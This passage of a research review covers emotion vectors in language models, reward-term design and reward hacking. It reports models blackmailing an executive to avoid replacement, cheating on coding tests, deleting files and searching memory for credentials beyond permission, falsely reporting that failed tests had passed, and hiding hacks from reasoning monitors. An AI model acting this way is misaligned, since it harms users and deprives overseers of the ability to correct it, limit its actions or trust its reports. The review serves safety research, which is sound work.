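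Such a model might also undo the training. It can predict people better if it represents their knowledge and desires separately from its own, so later training could rebuild the distinction. People face a similar pressure and still show some overlap, but it is unknown whether overlap that comes from a training term would last once the term was gone. An easy test would be to remove the overlap term in the landmark experiment and keep rewarding the blue agent for trapping the red one. As future work, Carauleanu and colleagues propose tests on "sleeper agents", models that hide their intentions for long periods.

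Overlap also offers no protection against an agent that deceives itself. If the agent came to believe that the espresso machine was in the bedroom, it would send Bob there and go there itself. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that false beliefs would probably harm the agent's performance. This is true of beliefs about the location of something the agent needs, but a false belief about whether its own actions are safe may not harm its performance at all.

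## Emotion concepts inside language models

Unlike the emotion analogues described so far, which researchers designed, some analogues in large language models arise without anyone designing them. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing anger helps the model predict what a customer will write. Further training, including reinforcement learning, teaches the model to play an assistant with a particular character. Developers cannot specify how that assistant should act in every situation, so the model may fall back on what it has learned about people, including how they act when they are afraid or desperate.

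The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for *emotion vectors* in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. The researchers say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that these representations make it behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would, but they stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. Anthropic also published a summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

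### Extracting 171 emotions

Each layer of a language model represents each word, or part of a word, in a text as a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a list of the same length, and researchers can measure how strongly the model's list for a word points in the vector's direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity in each one from the 50th word or word part onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average activity for stories about emotion $e$, the vector is

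$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the directions that explained half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, since these were unlikely to concern emotion.

To check that the vectors tracked meaning, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector grew more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector grew less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when this user had taken 8,000 mg than 1,000 mg, so it reflected the danger and not the user's cheerful mood.

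This check matters because much of the other evidence has a simpler explanation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, can also reveal which emotion a text is about, even when the text never names it. Reading an emotion from a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model represents more than the meanings of individual words. But an average of word vectors would hardly change when only one number in the text changes, and it could not explain why altering the model's activity changes its behavior.

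### Steering

*Steering* means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, \hat v_e$$

Here $h$ is the activity at some layer, $m$ is its usual size, $\hat v_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the emotion vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether steering changed the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about an activity, the higher the activity tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

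They then steered the model with emotion vectors at a strength of 0.5 while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the usual chess rating formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that were associated with preferred activities without steering also tended to raise an activity's score when added (a correlation of 0.85).

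### Blackmail and cheating

In the main safety test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic says the released model rarely does.

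The "desperate" vector became active while the model read other people's desperate emails, and again when it wrote its own response. It spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". When the researchers subtracted "calm", one response read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

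The "anger" and "nervous" vectors had less obvious effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This counted as less blackmail, but the executive was hardly safer. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. This second result is the study's best evidence that something like fear can restrain a model.

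The second experiment used coding tasks whose requirements the model could not meet honestly, though it could pass the tests by cheating, a form of reward hacking. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. After several failures, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase as 5% to 70%.

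Subtracting "calm" increased cheating, and the model's text included outbursts in capital letters and open discussion of the cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of the emotion that the researchers had added.

### When calm does harm

Making models calmer also has drawbacks. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust notes that activating the concepts "happy", "loving" and "calm" led Claude to agree with inaccurate statements.

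"Loving" is the vector closest to empathy. In all eight conversations that Sofroniew and colleagues used to separate the user's emotions from the assistant's, it became more active as the model was about to reply, even when the user had just called its last answer useless. At these natural levels, the model could still be frank, and it told a user who had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency that it was concerned. It became sycophantic when researchers amplified the vector. Warmth towards a user evidently doesn't guarantee concern for that user's interests, just as warmth towards a cat didn't for the robot that kept carrying it to its charger.

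Calm caused harm more directly in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic examined destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and had an early version of the model continue them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think.

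The effect seems to depend on whether the model deliberates. Positive emotions made it less likely to reason before acting, and that reasoning usually identified the risk. Vectors for being "cautious" or "perfectionist" reduced destructive actions in the same way. The blackmail and coding tests were different because they put the model under pressure to find a way out, and calm may have reduced that pressure. The two models may also respond differently. Either way, adding calm to prevent cheating could lead a model to delete more files.

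### Fear, guilt and pain

A vector labelled "afraid" may not do what fear does in an animal. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but don't reorganize its attention, decision speed or motivation the way emotions do in living things. It adds that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent patterns in Claude.

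There is little evidence on fear itself. Apart from the results for "nervous" and paranoia, most of it comes from work on pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain vector from 25 open models. They fine-tuned three of these models to stop denying that they could feel pain, then steered them and gave them buttons to press. Some buttons did harm, by erasing the model's own weights, those of another model, or photos that belonged to a user. Without steering, the models chose these buttons in at most 5% of trials, but with the pain vector they chose them in between 51% and 94%. They did so even when they got nothing in return for pressing the button. A fear vector of the same size produced far fewer harmful choices.

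This shows that fear is much less harmful than pain in these models, but not that it is protective. The models almost never made the harmful choice even without it, so fear could hardly have reduced it. Tagliabue and colleagues also found that threats to shut the model down activated the fear vector more than the pain vector, and that a user's suffering activated the fear vector more than harm to the model did. The fear vector therefore responds to danger to others as well as to the model. *Does GPT-2 have a fear direction?* reports a fear direction in a much smaller model, but could not confirm any coherent effect on behaviour.

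A model can represent guilt about an action and still take it. During training, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. While it considered emptying the files instead, a pattern for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but it emptied them anyway. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

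However, strongly amplifying a model's representation of wrongdoing can restrain its behavior. In another session, a pattern for "unsafe and risky code" was active while Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials that it lacked. When the researchers strongly amplified that pattern, the search largely stopped, often because the model refused to continue. In other contexts, patterns of this kind made the forbidden action easier. A designer therefore can't assume that strengthening a signal will strengthen whatever the model was already doing.

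### Replications and natural doses

Smaller replications support the claim that emotion vectors can change behaviour. Jeong steered nine small open models, and a separate classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 texts. However, Anthropic's extraction method did not transfer directly, and opposite emotions did not have opposite vectors in any of the models. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction increased or decreased blackmail in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Steering along the direction that represented the decision to blackmail was not a useful way to control it, although that direction was a more obvious target.

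The fullest follow-up, *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), is about cheating. The researchers had three open models write one set of stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well and another in which they went badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the two sets gave a vector for "task badness", about a third of which consists of emotions such as desperation, shame and frustration. The researchers then gave one model, Qwen3.6-27B, a coding task with contradictory tests and subtracted the vector at several strengths.

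| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies in honest runs that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible, but it usually kept submitting honest attempts until it reached the limit. Subtracting desperation alone at this strength left cheating at 64%, and subtracting a random direction left it unchanged. At −0.5, the model stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. An agent that can't register failure has no motive to cheat, but its reports are unreliable. The model still solved a normal version of the task every time, so an ordinary test of ability on that task would have missed the problem.

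The steering in these experiments was also much stronger than the natural changes. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of its activity. Steering at 0.25 shifts the activity by 25%, roughly ten times that rise. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes along this direction probably account for only part of the cheating. The pattern varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated, and in one test with ambiguous rules, steering had no effect on Gemma.

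Jhaveri and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial doses by repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers instead of steering it. The rejections made the model express more frustration and break more rules. For example, the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. This is better evidence that such states matter in ordinary use, but the researchers call their results preliminary, and repeated rejection might encourage cheating for reasons other than frustration.

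### Watching the vectors

Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors during training and use. A spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer scrutiny of what the model does next. Desperation can precede many kinds of misbehaviour, so developers wouldn't need to list them all beforehand.

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts with unusually high activity for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and reviewed the most worrying ones. It did not train the model directly on these measurements. Signs of distress helped Anthropic find badly posed tasks. In one session, a broken tool returned no output over 847 attempts, and activity for the concept "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds.

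A monitor of this kind would raise many false alarms. Emotion vectors reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write, so a high reading for "desperate" may come from a character in a story. There is also no clear danger level. In Qwen, 73% of the runs that never cheated reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative. If one picks a cheating run and an honest run at random, the cheating run has the larger rise about 77% of the time.

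A model may fail to report a state that can be measured in its activity. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the pain vector to open models and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' activity with at least 98% accuracy, and the same vector made Qwen2.5-32B delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials. Two smaller models learned to report the state after a little training, so the information was available to them.

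Anthropic warns that training could widen this gap between state and expression. A model trained not to express distress may keep the underlying representation and learn to mask it, and this concealment could generalize to other behavior. The company suggests shaping these representations earlier instead, by including more examples of composure under pressure in the pretraining text.

Experiments can test whether training removes a state or only hides it. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own narrated solutions to problems, which reduced the frustration it expressed when they rejected its answers. The fine-tuned model also broke fewer rules than the original, even when both continued from identical conversations. If it had only learned to sound calm, it should have kept breaking rules as often as the original.

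## The argument that an emotion term is either redundant or exploitable

Training that only hides a state improves what researchers measure and leaves the behaviour as it was. The same worry applies to any emotion analogue that enters the reward. As an argument, it has five steps:

1. A term added to the reward either leaves the best policies as they were or changes which policies are best.
2. If it leaves them as they were, it can't alter what a fully trained agent does.
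3. If it changes them, the agent optimises the *measured* quantity, such as a fear model's output, and not the danger that the quantity stands for.
4. The measurement is wrong somewhere.
5. Optimisation tends to find out where.

An emotion term would then be either redundant or exploitable. The first two steps are close to mathematical facts, and few people would dispute the fourth for a learned measure. People mostly disagree about the fifth step, and about whether every emotion analogue has to work through the reward.

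### Terms that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions to the reward are harmless in every possible world. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. On a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its usual reward plus

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

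The proof is short. The Q-function of the best policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This is the original equation with the new reward in place of $r$ and $Q - \Phi$ in place of $Q$, so $Q - \Phi$ is the best Q-function for the new reward. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. At cell B, the slippery step is worth 0.8 and the dry detour about 0.77. If B has a potential of −0.5, the values become 1.3 and about 1.27, and the cleaning robot still takes the slippery step.

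Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that the shift is the same for every policy. A policy that was 0.01 short of the best before the change is still 0.01 short afterwards.

Other additions to the reward can go badly wrong. In an example from the slides, a bicycle loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 per cell towards the goal, a move back loses 4 and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture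 slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar case, in which a robot footballer earns a bonus for touching the ball, so it keeps touching it and never tries to score.

### Subtracting fear is not harmless

According to the slides from Brown University, a harmless addition to the reward must, without discounting, sum to zero around any loop that returns the agent to its starting point. Suppose the robot steps from a cell with a fear of 0.1 into one with a fear of 0.3 and then steps back. With a fear factor of 0.5, the loop lowers its total reward by 0.2. Because fear is never negative, the sum can be zero only if fear is zero in every cell of the loop.

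Discounting hardly helps. The fear penalty depends only on the state the agent lands in, so the robot gets the same penalty whether it enters a cell from a neighbouring one or was already there and stayed. For the penalty to have the potential form, the two cells would need the same potential. The same is true of every other pair of neighbours, so fear would have to be equal everywhere, and a penalty that differs between dangerous and safe states can't have that form.

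A designer could put fear into the harmless form by setting $\Phi = -cF$, so that the agent loses reward when fear rises and regains it when fear falls. Suppose the fear factor is 1, the discount is 0.95, and a robot walks from a cell with no fear to one with a fear of 0.8. It loses 0.76. If it then walks away to a cell with no fear, it receives 0.8, which is worth 0.76 after discounting and cancels the loss. If it breaks the vase and the episode ends, it receives the same 0.8, because the potential has to be zero there too. The fear term is therefore redundant, since it gives the robot no extra reason to walk away rather than break the vase.

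Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition without the potential form can produce a worse policy in some world, unless the designer assumes more about the world. In a particular world, such an addition may still change nothing, as with fear penalties too small to move the cleaning robot off the slippery step.

"Worse" here means worse by the original reward. A designer who thinks that reward undervalues the vase wants the best policy to change. Failing the loop test is therefore not an objection in itself, and the case against the emotion term has to rest on the later steps.

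### What optimisation does to a learned measure

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how a measure can look good and still fail. A language model can give three answers, with these properties:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True worth | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
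| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The measure looks informative on ordinary data because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third almost never comes up. A policy that maximises the measured reward always gives the third answer, which lowers the average true worth from about 0.74 to 0.4. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls this a reduced form of reward hacking.

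*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment on this question, from 2023, in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a policy on an imperfect copy of its judgements. The true score rose roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the distance between the trained policy and the original one, and then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the measured and true scores grew predictably with optimisation.

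Agents that estimate their own future harm and must keep it under a limit are closer to fear models. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that whenever the multiplier on cost is above zero, training pushes the policy towards actions with a low *estimated* cost. Suppose five actions all have a true cost of 10, and the estimates are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the action estimated at 6. Temporal difference learning then uses that 6 as a target for earlier states, so the error spreads and can grow. In the paper's experiments, one such agent's estimates were severely low compared with the harm it did over 100 test episodes, and it kept to its limit poorly.

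Nothing in this mechanism requires the agent to know that it has a cost estimate. Choosing the lowest of several noisy numbers is enough.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that a low score on the penalised measure can accompany very different rates of cheating. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on coding problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test. Two of their monitors scored each answer for a sign of this cheating and subtracted a penalty from the reward. They ran training three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed. The final median score was zero in all six runs, but between 9% and 16% of the answers were cheats in three runs and between 88% and 94% were in the other three. The models in the second group had changed how their reasoning looked but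 still cheated.

Penalties of this kind do not always fail. Zhou and Tao used settings under which cheating was known to be common. They also mention earlier experiments in which a stronger penalty, combined with training that kept the model closer to its original behaviour, produced honest models.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the general case of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose a violation gains 1 and the penalty is 5. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, a violation loses 0.5 on average and the agent does better by obeying. If further training lowers the detection rate to 10%, a violation gains 0.5 on average, so the extra training has made the agent less safe. A better monitor moves the threshold at which violations increase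 reward, but Baum argues that the agent still has an incentive to evade detection.

An emotion term in the reward can fail in two ways. The agent can exploit errors in the detector, or it can accept the penalty in exchange for enough reward, as the fearful agent did in Seaquest when it traded lives for points. A more accurate detector fixes only the first problem, because a large enough reward can outweigh even a correctly measured danger.

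### Side effects, avoided in the wrong way

Hand-written measures go wrong too. An *impact penalty* reduces the agent's reward for making the world differ from some baseline, so the designer doesn't have to list every object the agent shouldn't break. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested several baselines in small grid worlds.

One natural baseline for the penalty is the starting state. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish, and the agent should walk to its goal and leave the dish alone. An agent with no penalty did this. Agents with the penalty took the dish off the belt, because the penalty also applied to changes caused by the belt.

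Another baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. In this test, a vase on the belt will break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent earns a reward for the rescue. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an agent that has rescued it keeps being penalized for the difference. The agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which removed the penalty. The researchers call this *offsetting*.

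They also fixed the problem by comparing each step only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. So a gamed penalty sometimes has a specific fault that a designer can find and fix. This fault was easier to find because the worlds were small enough for someone to see the vase go back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed later methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and concluded that important challenges remained.

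Terms that stand for empathy have a similar weakness. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that under their harms-only formula, the best policy might cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. For example, a robot could break someone's vase and make up for it with an hour of cleaning. They predicted this but did not observe it. Researchers did observe a failure with a fear term in Sidewalk, where an agent could stop its fear penalties by walking into the street.

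### Two findings from 2026

In October 2026 Google published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, along with a longer safety report. Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

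If those features track the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more and hiding more of it.

The other finding concerns what a model learns to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as academic papers and news articles. They taught one copy that its grader preferred a certain style of code and that another authority, such as its users or developers, preferred the opposite.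 They taught the other copy the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to widen from early to late versions, while comparisons that left out the grader showed little change. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version's promise-keeping depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model, though the gap changed much less in a second, weaker reward hacker.

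Neither Google nor Højmark and colleagues tested an emotion term. Google's result supports the fifth step of the argument, because the penalised sign stopped tracking the behaviour during training. Højmark and colleagues' result supports the third, because it suggests that training can make a model attend to the measure itself. A capable language model with a fear term might come to treat the fear model as another grader, but a DQN with two small networks has no beliefs about graders and could exploit its fear model only by finding that model's errors by chance.

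### Errors that do no damage

The fifth step is too strong if it means that every flawed measure fails eventually. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a measure that overstates every reward by the same constant. It still ranks all the options correctly, so no amount of selection by it lowers the true reward. Whether a flawed measure fails depends on whether its errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects for. The same paper cites work that found that true reward can follow several curves as optimisation increases, including steady improvement.

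According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimising a measure depends on whether extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. If they are, a very high measured score usually reflects real success, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

A constant error in the fear term can do harm if the agent is able to end an episode early, because the error then penalizes staying alive. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. A fear model that is slightly wrong everywhere may leave the robot's route unchanged, but one that gives a score of zero to a single type of vase leaves a vase of that type unprotected when it stands on the shortest path to the exit.

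### Agents that are still learning

The strongest reply to the argument disputes its second step. An emotion term can greatly affect a real agent, which learns from limited data with a network that forgets, even if the term would have no effect on a fully trained one.

In Adventure Seeker, the best policy turns back near the edge with or without fear, though it may turn back slightly sooner with it. According to the second step of the argument, fear should therefore be almost redundant there. Yet the plain DQN kept falling throughout training, while the agents with a fear model stopped. Harm during training counts as well. Ng and colleagues found that a good potential can substantially reduce learning time, and a robot that learns sooner may break fewer vases while learning, even if its final policy is the same.

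I think this reply refutes the claim that a redundant term is useless. It also suggests an experiment that Lipton and colleagues did not run, in which fear enters as a potential-based shaping term with $\Phi = -cF$. If the falls stopped just as quickly, the benefit would come from the fear model's memory, and a designer could get it without imposing a net penalty for danger. If they didn't, the agent would need the net penalty, which brings the risks described in the later steps.

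### Limits and overrides

A second reply is that the argument covers only terms in the reward. A constraint has no fixed penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh, and an override acts whatever the reward is. This is correct, and constraints and overrides therefore avoid the Seaquest problem, but they can still fail when the measure is wrong. The agent that underestimated its costs was working under a constraint, and the Road Runner agent found a position where the Blocker did not recognise the danger.

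*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that limits are in one respect *more* sensitive to error. An agent that overestimates every reward by 10 still chooses the right action, because only the order matters, but one that underestimates every cost by 10 will judge a true cost of 35 to be within a limit of 25.

Overrides also depend on the quality of whatever takes over. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent explored freely until a danger estimate crossed a threshold, and a separately trained safety policy then took control. The agent made no mistakes in three runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst one. On a version of Cart-Pole, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, because the estimate crossed the threshold too late for that policy to recover.

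### Erring towards caution

A designer can also make the detector pessimistic, since an agent avoids states whose danger it overestimates but enters states whose danger it underestimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its detector to overestimate the chance of failure and blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost, drawn from a memory of dangerous experience, where the agent would otherwise underestimate harm. This cost closely resembles intrinsic fear, except that it counts towards a limit.

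Another method trains several detectors and acts on their average estimate plus a multiple of the spread. Suppose five detectors put the chance of a broken vase at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%. The average is 10%, which is below a limit of 15%. The standard deviation is also about 10%, so adding it once gives about 20%, which is over the limit, and the robot stays away. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a bound of this kind to correct underestimation.

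The bound fails when the detectors all make the same mistake. If all five have learned from glass vases and give a clay one a score of 2%, there is no spread to add. *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that caution also narrows what the agent may do, and when caution is built into the reward, it can make the agent freeze, as in Sidewalk. A cautious detector does make exploitable errors rarer. It is a good reply to the fifth step when missed opportunities matter little, but a weaker one when the agent has to work close to danger, as the robot barber does.

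### Changing the situations instead of the reward

Regret-based training avoids the first step because it adds nothing to the reward, so the agent gets no reward for making its regret look small. This makes it the clearest way out of the dilemma, and the maze experiments support the method.

Measurement errors now affect the adversary, which can choose the wrong levels if its estimate of regret is biased. The method also doesn't stop the agent from breaking a vase if the reward doesn't account for the damage.

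### Telling avoidance from gaming

An agent that avoids danger and one that only avoids setting off the danger detector can both finish training with a fear score of zero. Several tests would distinguish them.

| Test | Real avoidance | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Count actual harms separately from the fear score | Both fall | Fear falls and harms don't |
| Score the trained policy with a detector that played no part in training | Both detectors give low scores | Only the training detector does |
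| Raise the reward for taking a risk | Harms stay level | Harms jump past some reward |
| Give two copies of a language model opposite beliefs about what the detector flags | Both behave alike | Each does what its detector would miss |

The separate count is the most important. Zhou and Tao ran the code their models wrote against tests the models hadn't seen, and without those tests their six runs would have looked equally successful. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) shows why the count has to be separate from the reward as well as from the penalty. On one task, where the reward depended on reports about a repair, the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repair got worse. On another, the reward measured work actually done. The model did more of it after training, partly by using resources it had no permission to use, which a check on the quality of the work would not have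 detected.

Counting harms takes many episodes when the harms are rare. A tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes one in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes. Those episodes should include the conditions in which the fear model is most likely to be wrong, such as clay vases for a robot that trained on glass. The tester also needs more than one agent, because Zhou and Tao's runs differed so much by seed alone.

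A second detector requires fewer resources, but it must be trained on different data from the first, or it will miss the same cases. It must also score the policy after training. Zhou and Tao's monitors had all passed a test on earlier data before they failed in use.

The last test in the table adapts the method of Højmark and colleagues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), their full paper, suggests that researchers could use the method to study other dispositions. It would suit a language model with a fear or empathy term, but not a robot that has no beliefs about its detector.

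A held-out detector also becomes less reliable once a team uses it to choose between agents. If the team trains 50 agents and keeps the one with the lowest score on the held-out detector, it has optimised against that detector too, and will tend to pick an agent whose faults the detector misses. The team then needs a third measure that it has not used to choose anything.
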